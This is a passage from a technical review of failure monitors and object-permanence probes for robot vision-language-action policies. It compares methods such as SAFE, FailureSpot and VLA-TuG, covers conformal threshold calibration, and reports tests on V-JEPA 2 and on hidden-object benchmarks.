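In simulation SAFE loses little on unseen tasks, but on the real arm its score drops from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. Gu and colleagues suspect that the failures in their 13 real tasks have less in common than those in simulation. When π0-FAST fails in LIBERO, its movements usually become unstable and the arm ends up in odd positions outside the camera's view. A monitor that has learned to detect this on seven tasks will also detect it on three more, which makes the simulated results look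 more general than they are.

Some alarms also come suspiciously early. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first timestep, when the arm had hardly moved. At that point the activations can reflect little besides the starting scene, the instruction and the arm's position, so these alarms probably indicate that the case is hard rather than that something has gone wrong. The monitors for missed objects also tended to pick up the difficulty of a scene.

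### Setting the threshold with 19 successful runs

SAFE's risk score can only rise, so a score of 1.9 may be alarming after five steps and normal after a hundred. Gu and colleagues set the threshold with functional conformal prediction, which uses whole score curves from a calibration set of successful runs. This set must not include any runs used to train the monitor.

Suppose there are 19 of them, and the aim is a false alarm in at most 10 percent of successful runs. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

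1. Compute the mean score μ(t) at each timestep t from some other successful runs.
2. For each of the 19 calibration runs, find its largest excess over the mean curve, M = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)).
3. Sort the 19 values and take number k = ⌈(19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 18, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. Set the threshold at μ(t) plus this value.

If the 18th smallest excess is 2.5 and the mean score is 6.0 at step 50 and 11.0 at step 100, the thresholds at those steps are 8.5 and 13.5. A run that scores 8.1 at step 50 and 13.9 at step 100 is below the first threshold but exceeds the second, which sets off an alarm. Gu and colleagues also let the margin vary over time, so that it is wider where successful runs differ more from each other.

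The 10 percent follows from counting ranks. If a new successful run is comparable with the 19, meaning that any order of the 20 runs was equally likely, its largest excess is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th, from smallest to largest. It causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the 18th smallest calibration value and so ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2/20 chance. Because the procedure uses each run's largest excess, the 10 percent applies to a whole run and not to each of its hundreds of steps. With fewer than nine calibration runs, k would exceed the number of runs, so no finite threshold could meet the 10 percent target.

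The guarantee has limits that a builder can easily overlook:

- **It is an average over possible calibration sets.** With 19 particular runs, luck may put the threshold too low. There is about an 8 percent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20 percent.
- **It covers only comparable runs.** On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate was above the target in three of the five test settings.
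- **It does not cover failures.** No failed run enters the calculation. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the 10 percent target and catch about 10 percent of failures.

Gu and colleagues write that an alarm signals a failure "with nominal confidence", which is 90 percent in this example. The chance that an alarm is correct can be much lower, because it also depends on how rare failures are. If 5 percent of runs fail and the monitor catches 60 percent of those, only 24 percent of its alarms are correct at a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

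A builder can guarantee that a monitor will catch some share of failures only if the calibration set includes failed runs. Podolinsky and colleagues test each candidate threshold on both successful and failed runs, and keep it only if its results would be very unlikely for a threshold that missed either the false-alarm target or the detection target. With targets of false alarms on at most 20 percent of successes and timely alarms on at least 35 percent of failures, they found an acceptable threshold in 7 of 14 experiments, and both targets held on new runs of the seen tasks in all seven. In the other seven, the method returned no threshold, which is useful to know before deployment.

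These two targets also give a minimum share of alarms that are correct. The minimum was 71 percent in their data, where well over half of the runs failed. For a robot that fails in 5 percent of runs, the same targets give a minimum of 8 percent.

### When does a failed run start to fail?

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as failing, including the early ones where the robot is doing fine. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, object that this blurs the difference between normal and failing behaviour. They had people mark the moment at which each failure began. Since this takes a lot of work, their method needs such labels for only 15 percent of the runs:

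1. It computes rough labels from the planned movements. Large movements, and successive plans that disagree, count as signs of failure.
2. It trains a small network to predict these labels from the VLA's activations.
3. It picks the runs on which this network is least certain, has people label them, and trains the network further on those labels.

FailureSpot was trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. On π0, the better of its two versions distinguished failing from normal timesteps in unseen tasks with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for the corresponding version of SAFE. For whole runs, the AUROCs were 0.818 and 0.677. FailureSpot brought no such gain on OpenVLA, where the same version scored 0.503 on whole runs of unseen tasks, about chance level, and the LSTM version scored 0.561. All of these tests were in simulation.

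The rough labels may be part of the reason. Ma and colleagues report that OpenVLA tends to fail by freezing, while π0-FAST tends to swing its arm about. The formula for the rough labels gives a frozen arm a low failure score, because the arm hardly moves and its plans agree with one another. Networks trained only on these labels scored about 0.76 on whole runs with π0-FAST, but between 0.36 and 0.43 with OpenVLA, which is worse than guessing.

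Podolinsky and colleagues did nearly the opposite with their monitor, VLA-TuG, an LSTM that reads a layer of the VLA's vision-language part. From failed runs, they trained it only on the steps before the failure began, and they labelled all of those steps as failing. They reason that the later steps teach a monitor what a failed run looks like, and that an alarm is most useful before the failure begins.

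They score each monitor by the share of failures it flags by the time they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Random alarms would score at most 20 percent. The table shows results on unseen tasks for two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. LIBERO-X is a larger set of simulated tasks, and in some LIBERO-10 runs an object blocks the main camera's view.

| Test on unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM | SAFE, running sum | FailureSpot |
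|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 20.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 26.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Real arm, GR00T | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 | – |

VLA-TuG leads most clearly when the robot needs a skill that the monitor wasn't trained on. On the real arm, all the monitors perform about as well as random alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because every monitor used the layer chosen for VLA-TuG, and Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented FailureSpot from its description because its code isn't public.

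The two papers also score early alarms differently. FailureSpot's timestep score penalises an alarm that comes long before anything goes wrong. The VLA-TuG measure gives such an alarm full credit if the run later fails, so a monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks from the first frame. The timestep score is more relevant to a builder who wants to stop the arm just before it hits something, and the VLA-TuG measure to one who plans to hand difficult jobs to a person from the start.

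### Measuring progress without failure data

Failed runs can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid them by training a linear probe to read how much of the task remains. In a successful run of T steps, the label at step t is 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 to 0. The monitor then checks whether the robot is behind schedule:

score = probe output − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

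If successful runs last 200 steps on average, 40 percent of the task should remain at step 120. A probe output of 0.65 at that point gives a score of 0.25.

The probe was tested on π0.5 with six simulated tasks. It was trained on 300 successful runs and reached an AUROC of 0.909 on whole runs, while the running-sum version of SAFE, also trained on 300 failed runs, reached 0.930. On unseen tasks they scored about the same, with 0.900 for the probe and 0.896 for SAFE. On single timesteps the probe scored 0.788 and SAFE 0.894. With false alarms held to 5 percent, the probe caught 64 percent of failures by the end of the run and SAFE caught 77 percent, but the probe raised its alarms earlier, on average 60 percent of the way through the run compared with 75 percent for SAFE.

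Elapsed time is part of the formula, so the score rises even if the probe's output never changes. Anyone who builds such a monitor should check that it predicts failure better than elapsed time alone.

On a real arm, with 20 test runs for each of six tasks, the progress probe has a published average AUROC of 0.78 for single timesteps. FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual the activations are, has 0.69. Averaging the six published task results gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, which reverses their order. The published averages may pool the runs of all tasks. When Bhardwaj and colleagues held tasks out of training, the two ways of averaging agree, and the probe leads by 0.81 to 0.69. But the probe's AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26 when it had trained on that task and 0.84 when it hadn't. With only 20 runs per task, differences between these methods on real robots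 are hard to trust.

### Learning from predictions of the future

Robot companies have far more recordings of ordinary operation than labelled failures. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to prepare a monitor before it sees any labels. The researchers trained an image encoder on 25 hours of unlabelled robot video so that a second network could predict the encoder's features a moment later from the encoder's current output and the robot's commands. They then added the encoder to a vision-language model with four billion parameters and trained the combined model on labelled runs to output the current phase of the task, such as "pick" or "place", and the probabilities of failure and completion.

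RoboMonitor has its own encoder and takes only the instruction and camera images as input, not the policy's activations. It can therefore be used with any robot controller, but its output describes what the cameras show rather than what the policy represents. It is also much slower than a probe, at about 0.2 seconds per prediction.

The preparation helped more with phases than with failures. After training on 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the correct phase 93 percent of the time, more often than a rival model trained on 100. But its average precision for failures was only 46 percent, compared with 59 percent for the rival trained on the same 52 runs, which had previously learned from both failed and successful runs. When both were trained on 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor had the higher average precision for failures, at 72 percent compared with 68.

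Ajith and colleagues also let the monitor trigger recovery movements on a real two-armed robot that packs reels. In 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and the robot recovered from 13 of them, with no unnecessary recoveries. Knowing the phase of the task narrows down what went wrong, since a failure during "pick" is unlikely to be a bad placement. But it doesn't show whether the robot missed the reel because it had the reel's position wrong or because the gripper slipped.

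Other monitors use predicted activations while the robot works. Ma and colleagues describe Foresight, which detects failures in long tasks from the activations of a world model that takes the robot's actions as input.

### Naming the type of failure

VLA-TuG has a second output that is meant to provide the missing diagnosis. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failures into ten types, including a failed grasp, acting on the wrong object, putting the right object in the wrong place, and getting stuck. They merged the rarest types before testing, which left seven for LIBERO-X and five for the real arm. The table shows diagnostic accuracy at the first alarm, weighting each type equally.

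| Test | Guessing | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Right type in top three, unseen (guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 14.3% | 34.2% | 25.5% | 59.9% (42.9%) |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 14.3% | 35.6% | 22.6% | 56.3% (42.9%) |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 14.3% | 33.6% | 20.3% | 56.3% (42.9%) |
| Real arm | 20.0% | 54.3% | 21.7% | 70.4% (60.0%) |

On seen tasks, the activations clearly carry some information about the type of failure. On unseen tasks, the top prediction is wrong in roughly 75 to 80 percent of cases, and on the real arm it is hardly better than random guessing. These figures count only failed runs that set off an alarm. A deployed robot would also get a failure type for every false alarm.

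Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using the three most likely failure types to choose a response, for example by preparing for the riskiest of them. But three of seven types is still a broad diagnosis, and on unseen LIBERO-X tasks the list omits the correct type in at least 40 percent of cases.

### Has the policy lost the object?

The "wrong object" failure type is the closest thing to a perception error that any of these monitors predicts. It made up 37 percent of failures in LIBERO-X, but the published accuracies don't separate it from the other types. On the real arm it made up only 1.2 percent of failures, about three runs, so it had to be merged with other types.

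Even a perfect "wrong object" alarm wouldn't identify the cause of a failure, because the labels describe only what the robot did. A robot that mistakes the milk for the ketchup gets the same label as one that identifies both correctly but ignores the instruction, as the VLAs of Jiang and colleagues often seemed to do. If the arm knocks over the cup, the failure is labeled "object displacement" whether the network failed to register the cup or the arm swung too wide. Dropping the bowl gets that label too.

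The most direct evidence that a failure monitor can overlook a wrong target comes from *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026), a separate study of progress probes on π0.5. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to a peach, and left the scene as it was. The robot still went for the original fruit in all 10 runs. In a similar test on recorded runs, the probe's output was almost the same with either instruction. A monitor built on this probe would therefore probably show normal progress while the robot fetched the wrong fruit.

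That probe read the first layer of the VLA's language model, where information from the image and instruction has had little opportunity to combine. Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a new probe on layer 10 to treat a changed instruction as "no progress yet", and its output did respond to the change. But the new probe was much worse at measuring ordinary progress, explaining 33 percent of the variance compared with 95 percent for the first probe.

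Much of a progress probe's signal may be visible in the camera image. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built and which has never controlled a robot. This probe detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5. PaliGemma has no plan or target, so most of the signal must come from how the scene looks.

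A high failure score is therefore weak evidence that the policy has lost or misidentified an object, and a low one is weak evidence that it hasn't. Showing that the score responds to lost objects would require removing an object's information from the activations without changing the scene, then checking whether the score rises before the arm makes a mistake. Without such evidence, a builder who needs to know whether perception failed has to run an object readout, such as a probe for a cup, alongside the failure monitor. If the failure score is high and the probe's score is low although a second camera shows a cup, a perception error is a reasonable first guess.

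## Objects hidden from view

A cup probe may give a low score because something is blocking the robot's view of the cup. Whether that score is an error depends on what the robot saw earlier, so a builder has to decide what the network should represent before testing whether it does.

### The right belief in three situations

Suppose the cup stands behind the bowl with its rim showing. The right answer is "present", with some doubt about the cup's exact position and, if very little shows, about whether it is a cup at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, measure how much of an object is hidden as

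severity = (full area − visible area) / full area

where both areas are in pixels and the full area comes from the same scene without the object in front. A cup that would cover 600 pixels but shows only 150 has a severity of 0.75. Reporting a probe's accuracy separately for light and heavy severity shows where it stops working.

Suppose someone slides a cereal box in front of the cup and hides it completely. The right answer is still "present". Psychologists call this expectation object permanence, and *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found it in infants of three and a half months. Confidence should still fall with time, because someone may move the cup unseen. If such cups stay in one place for two days on average and leave at a constant rate, the chance that the cup is still there after t days is e^(−t/2), which is 99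 percent after half an hour and 61 percent after a day. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) builds on a survival model of this kind. It also distinguishes a miss, where the robot can see the place and finds no object, from no evidence, where the place is out of view, and only a miss is a reason to think the cup is gone.

In the third situation, the robot has never seen a cup, and parts of the kitchen are hidden. The right answer is "unknown", with a probability based on how often cups turn up in such places. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a cup behind the cereal box, a 30 percent chance of one in the drawer, and a 40 percent chance of none. If the robot looks behind the box and finds no cup, the first probability drops to zero and the others grow in proportion, to 43 percent for the drawer and 57 percent for no cup. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for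 Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) applies the same rule to many weighted guesses about an object's location. If the object isn't in the places the robot can see, guesses there lose all their weight, while guesses in hidden places keep theirs.

A cup probe has no output for "unknown". A score of 0.5 could come from a hidden cup or from a badly lit one in plain view. A builder therefore also needs to check, usually with a depth camera, whether the place in question is visible, because a low score is evidence that the cup is absent only if the place can be seen.

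### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

It is hard to test whether a network represents a hidden object, because the test must not let the network see the object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, solved this for V-JEPA 2, the world model that predicts activations. They used the predictor from its general video training, in three sizes called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, and left the weights frozen. The test works like this:

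1. They render a video of a ball moving along a row. At a chosen moment the ball either carries on or vanishes. The two versions are identical before that moment, and afterwards they differ only in the strip along the ball's path.
2. They remove the strip from the encoder's input from that moment on. The predictor fills in the missing activations, written ẑ, from everything else. Its only evidence of the ball is the half-second in which the ball was visible.
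3. The encoder processes both complete versions, including the strip. This gives two sets of reference activations, z_present and z_absent.
4. They check which of the two references ẑ is closer to.

They repeat this for 60 scenes and report the share in which the prediction is closer to "present". There is one result for every 0.27 seconds, because the model processes frames in pairs. To see how close each decision was, they also compute a signed distance,

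e = (|ẑ − z_absent| − |ẑ − z_present|) / |z_present − z_absent|

where |a − b| adds up the absolute differences between two sets of activations. If the prediction is 52 units from "absent" and 50 from "present", and the references are 40 units apart, then e = 2/40 = 0.05. A positive value means the prediction is closer to "present".

Two controls guard against false conclusions. In the never-shown control, the video contains no ball, so any "present" results come from bias. In the exit control, used for balls hidden in boxes, the ball leaves the picture as an empty box closes. A model that retains only the information that there was a ball somewhere will treat this case like a ball in the box.

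The table gives results for ViT-H by time since the ball was last visible. The "copied view" rows show the score a model would get if it simply kept the encoder's last activations for the region.

| Test | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, never shown | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving ball, copied view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
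| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary ball, copied view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The rate at which the moving ball is scored as "present" drops from 92 percent to zero in a single step. The other two model sizes show much the same drop. The 92 percent is partly bias, since the predictor also fills the strip with something closer to a ball in 30 percent of scenes that never had one. The predictor represents a stationary ball for longer, but after about the first second it does far worse than a copy of the last view.

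A trace of the ball remains in the prediction, but it is too weak to bring the prediction closer to the scene with the ball than to the one without it. The signed distance falls only from +0.014 to −0.030 in that step, compared with −0.094 for the never-shown control. Xie and Alanwar also placed the predictions on a scale from 0 for "absent" to 1 for "present". Half a second after the moving ball disappeared from view, the prediction was at 0.43, the never-shown control at 0.14 and the copied view at 0.87.

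### A probe on the encoder can report an object that the predictor has dropped

The most important result for monitor design comes from videos in which a box closes over the ball and moves on. A linear probe on the encoder's activations for the box detected whether there was a ball inside with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 throughout the 3.5 seconds tested. The predictor receives such activations as input. But when the box opened after half a second and the predictor had to fill in the contents, the encoder's probe detected a ball in only 2 percent of the predictor's outputs, and in none after longer delays.

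Suppose a robot plans with a model like this, and someone puts a box over the cup. A monitor with a probe on the encoder would correctly report "cup present". But the planner chooses movements by comparing predicted grids, in which the box would be empty, so it might push the box off the table. Someone reading the monitor's log would see a cup represented throughout and look for the fault in the wrong place. The remedy is to run the same probe on the predictor's output as well and raise an alarm when the two results differ.

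A probe trained specifically on the predictor's output would make the predictor look better for planning than it is. When Xie and Alanwar trained such a probe, it separated scenes with a ball in the box from the controls with an accuracy of at least 0.99. The output therefore contains information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses for a visible ball. A planner that measures distances between grids needs the encoder's form.

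The encoder's activations can show what is in a closed box for only a limited time. The encoder processes a window of about 4.3 seconds at once, including frames from before the box closed, and carries nothing from one window to the next. The version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot movements encodes each frame separately, so its grid for a closed box contains no information from earlier frames. Xie and Alanwar did not test that version.

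With real hands, the encoder itself largely stops representing the hidden object. Xie and Alanwar took first-person videos of hands closing and opening, and inserted a coin on the open palm. While the palm was open, a probe on the encoder's activations detected the coin with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.89. Once the hand had closed, accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A monitor on the encoder would therefore stop reporting the coin too, and comparing the encoder with the predictor would not reveal the loss.

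### Why the predictor loses the ball, and an exception

During training, V-JEPA 2 has to fill in about 90 percent of each video. In the tests above, most of the picture stayed visible, and Xie and Alanwar suspect that the predictor then fills a gap from its surroundings at the same instant instead of from the past. In a further test that fits this idea, they left the strip visible again in the last four frames, with the ball in it. This should have made it obvious that the ball had been there all along, but only the result right next to those frames changed, from 0 to 15 percent "present".

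They also hid a random 90 percent of the remaining picture, as in training, and masked a block ahead of the ball in every frame. With ViT-H, the ball now registered as "present" in 87 to 100 percent of scenes for 1.1 seconds, before the share dropped to 27 percent. The other two sizes still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. The ViT-H result is of little help to a robot with an unobstructed camera, because its network normally receives the whole picture.

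Two other kinds of video model did no better overall. The larger version of VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, reconstructed a large hidden ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not reconstruct it at all. Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts the next piece of a video from the earlier ones, so Xie and Alanwar compared the likelihoods it assigned to a ball and to an empty space when a box opened. The table shows how much this comparison favoured the ball beyond each control, in units of log-likelihood, where a positive number suggests that the model remembered the ball.

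| Box | Time hidden | Compared with never-shown | Compared with exit control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

The evidence that Cosmos keeps track of a ball in a box holds up under both controls when the box is stationary. When the box moves, the evidence holds up only under the never-shown control. The exit control shows that Cosmos merely predicts a ball somewhere in the scene.

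### Training the belief in, and the phantom objects that follow

The predictor needs little training to keep representing a hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar trained it for 3,000 steps, in less than an hour on one graphics processor, using rendered scenes in which balls enter boxes that later open. For a moving box, the share of "present" results rose from at most 5 percent to 100 percent at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, while both controls stayed at zero. The same program produced the training and test scenes, so a perfect score is not surprising. With natural video backgrounds, the share was 85 to 97 percent.

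The trained predictor keeps predicting the ball even when later frames show that it is gone. In one test, the ball vanished and the last four frames showed the strip empty, but the predictor still filled the hidden part of the video with a ball in 65 to 100 percent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. If someone takes the cup away behind the cereal box and then removes the box, a monitor that reads such a predictor could still report a cup in the hidden interval, despite the empty table. It is unknown whether the training weakens the model's other abilities.

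Xie and Alanwar used a milder form of training to produce a predictor that can revise its predictions. They trained it on natural video, often hiding a region only from some point onwards. The predictor continued to represent a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds, and when the end of the video showed an empty strip, the share of "present" results fell to 5 percent by 0.8 seconds. It was weaker at predicting position. At 0.8 seconds, 77 percent of its predictions were closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last seen.

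For real hands, the encoder needed training too. A first attempt trained only the predictor, using only videos in which the hand either held a coin or had never held one. The predictor learned a shortcut and predicted a coin in every test where someone had taken the coin away just before the hand closed. Adding such videos and boxes to the training data, and also training the encoder, removed this error on the few test videos available. But the model's score on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark of physical plausibility, fell from 84.2 percent to 27.2 and 30.6 percent in two training runs, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

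IntPhys-2019 scores are a poor guide to object permanence. The benchmark pairs possible videos with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and a model passes a pair if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video. ViT-H scored 84.2 percent before any of this training, although it lost track of a hidden moving ball within 0.27 seconds. Training with boxes raised the score to 93.3 percent. Training on similar scenes without the box task raised it to 94.3 percent, but that predictor still couldn't keep track of a ball in a closed box. Even training on scenes in which objects jumped to random places in every frame raised the score, to 88.7 percent. The ranking of these variants also changed with the scoring rule.

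Judging a model by the videos it generates has the same limitation for a monitor. Zhang and colleagues rendered 1.5 million training examples of hidden and solid objects and trained a 16-billion-parameter video model on them. In blind comparisons by 20 people, it ranked first of the four models that continue a given video. This is evidence that training improves the generated videos, but it doesn't show which activations a monitor should read or how quickly they would respond to an object's removal.

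Except for those involving hands, the V-JEPA 2 results all come from one renderer. Nobody has run the paired test on real videos of objects passing behind others. A builder using a different world model should run the test on it before relying on these figures.

### Models with a built-in memory

Some world models have a memory meant for objects out of view. FloWM keeps a map of the floor as a grid of activations and shifts its contents at five fixed velocities (standing still, and one cell per step in each of four directions). McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, tested it in a simulated room with six sliding blocks. After 70 camera frames, the model had to track the blocks for another 70 steps without any. They then tested whether a probe could identify the exact cell of each block.

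The result depended heavily on the probe. A linear probe that used one cell at a time found 66 percent of the blocks outside the camera's field of view. A convolutional probe that used the whole grid found 89 percent, but it had seven million weights per block colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself. For blocks within the field of view, the two probes' results agreed. The large probe therefore inferred some of the hidden blocks' positions from information spread over several cells. A monitor with such a probe might report a hidden object's position correctly even though the model doesn't store it in a form its other parts can easily use.

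FloWM's memory also failed when blocks moved in ways its five velocities don't cover. It found only 3.5 percent of out-of-view blocks that moved diagonally, and 11 percent after further training on such motion. A conventional tracker, which stores each block's position and velocity as numbers, found 93 percent. But the tracker received the blocks' outlines and nearly exact positions from the simulator. It also found only 5 percent of fast blocks until McMillen and Yilmaz added the higher speed to its list of allowed speeds, after which it found 94 percent. Tests of monitors on hidden objects should include movements that the memory's designers did not plan for.

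A readout may track hidden objects using a direction that the model does not depend on. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) found a direction associated with hidden objects in three small models that predict object positions. Removing it made predictions worse while objects were hidden, in all nine combinations of model and training run. However, removing a random direction of matching size made predictions even worse on average, so the first result does not show that the models use the direction associated with hidden objects.

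### When the sensors never showed it

A probe can't recover information that the sensors never captured. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe two ways this makes a world model unsafe. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell from its observations whether something is wrong now. In a prediction gap, it would recognise the failure once it happened but can't predict it.

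Their example of an estimation gap is a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72 °C, but an ordinary camera shows temperature only indirectly, through melting. They trained one world model on camera images alone and another on both camera and infrared images. Each model had a safety filter meant to lift the pan in time. The filter with infrared lifted it in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

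In the prediction gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The rice was visible to the camera only after it spilled. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once.

A builder can look for an estimation gap with a linear probe that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the encoder's activations. Kim and colleagues compute

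share of uncertainty removed = (H − L) / H

where H is the uncertainty about the label without any observation, and L is the probe's average penalty on new data, the same −ln(p) used to train a cup probe. If 10 percent of moments are unsafe, H is 0.325, and a probe with an average penalty of 0.26 removes 20 percent of the uncertainty. For the wax, the camera removed 22 percent and infrared 80 percent. The camera probe's accuracy was 87 percent, which sounds fine, but its average accuracy over safe and unsafe moments was only 63 percent.

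This check doesn't detect a prediction gap. With the rice, the camera removed 96 percent of the uncertainty about whether a spill had already happened. To find the gap, Kim and colleagues had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with the real outcomes. Overall accuracy was 98.2 percent for the camera-only model and 98.5 percent for the model with touch, because most moments are easy to predict. When the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75 percent of the time.

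They tested a remedy for each gap that needs only a camera once the robot is in use:

- **For the wax,** they trained a model that receives camera images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera still gave it no better information about the temperature, so it often lifted the pan much too early. It had learned what to do, but not when.
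- **For the rice,** they lowered the alarm threshold. Using 50 recorded spills as a calibration set, they chose thresholds that should let through about 12 percent of spills. For the camera-only model this meant stopping at a predicted risk of just 2 percent, compared with 24 percent for the model with touch. Both then spilled in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only robot poured in 18 percent of trials and the one with touch in 60 percent.

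The lower threshold makes the camera-only robot as safe as the other one, but it also blocks most harmless movements. Adding a sensor would be better where possible.

### How robot policies behave when the target is hidden

VLAs fail about half the time when part of the target is hidden. Li and colleagues added objects to LIBERO scenes to block the camera's view of the target, its destination, or both. They kept only scenes in which a recorded demonstration still worked. With one fixed camera, five VLAs succeeded in 88 to 96 percent of runs in the original scenes and in 41 to 57 percent with the extra objects. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist raised success rates by 2 to 8 percentage points in the original scenes and by 22 to 46 in the blocked ones. Much of the loss therefore comes from missing visual information.

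They also trained a model that, before choosing a movement, generates an image of what the wrist camera would show. This raised success in the blocked scenes to 65 percent, and a real wrist image raised it to 74 percent. A monitor should not treat the generated image as a second observation. If the model has wrongly inferred a cup behind the bowl, the generated image will show that cup, and a detector run on the image will find it.

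*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks in simulated homes. The target may be among other objects, beneath them or in a closed drawer. In a fourth task, two upside-down mugs drop onto a surface, one of them over a ball, and the robot has to lift that mug. The table shows each policy's success rate without training on these tasks.

| Policy | Among other objects | Beneath objects | In a drawer | Ball under a mug |
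|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 8.2% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 14.1% | 11.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| DreamZero | 18.0% | 13.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 17.2% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

The policies rarely got far enough in the mug task for it to test object permanence. A comparison program that lifted a random mug succeeded in 17.3 percent of runs. Another program with the same grasping method used a vision-language model to remember where the ball had gone, and it succeeded in 28.2 percent. If grasping works equally well on both mugs, perfect memory would have doubled the random program's rate to 34.6 percent, so the second program chose the right mug about 80 percent of the time. The policies scored far below the random program, so they mostly failed to lift any mug. Guru and colleagues also caution that the drawer task may be too unlike the policies' training.

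They also point out that the openly released general-purpose policies that can attempt the mug task without extra training have no memory of earlier frames. A probe on such a policy can't show that it has a memory of the ball, because the policy receives only the current image. If the application requires object permanence, either the monitor must keep its own record or the policy must be given a memory. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the second option, with a memory built by scanning the room with a movable head camera.

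The first column of the table is more relevant to perception. With five or more objects close to the target, every policy succeeded less than half as often as with none. In 200 runs that Guru and colleagues examined, almost the whole drop came from reaching for or grasping the wrong object. The policies also tended to fail in the same scenes. Three of them all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with the 5 or 6 expected if their successes were independent. Guru and colleagues suspect that the cause is the data that all the policies share. Only about 17 percent of a sample of DROID recordings had four or more objects near the target, and the instructions almost never mentioned a hidden object. Because the policies tend to fail together, running a second policy as a cross-check may add little to a monitor in cluttered scenes.

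### Looking for a hidden object

A robot that can represent "unknown" can take it into account when choosing what to do. Koh, Dinesh and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability*, built a system that fetches an object which may be hidden under a cover, confused with a similar one or missing altogether. The system divides its belief among the objects it has seen, "present but not yet seen" and "absent". If it has found no objects at the start, it assigns 81 percent of its belief to "not yet seen" and 19 percent to "absent". It can then look from another angle, remove the cover, grasp an object or defer (decline to grasp anything).

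In simulation, the system succeeded in 19 of 25 runs, counting a decision to defer as success when the target was absent. The best of four other methods adapted to the same robot succeeded in 12. When Koh and colleagues removed the option to defer, the system failed all five runs with an absent target. When they instead erased its memory between views, it failed all five runs with a partly hidden target, up from two. But its successes with covered targets rose from three to five, and its total fell only to 18. With five runs per situation, only the largest differences are meaningful.

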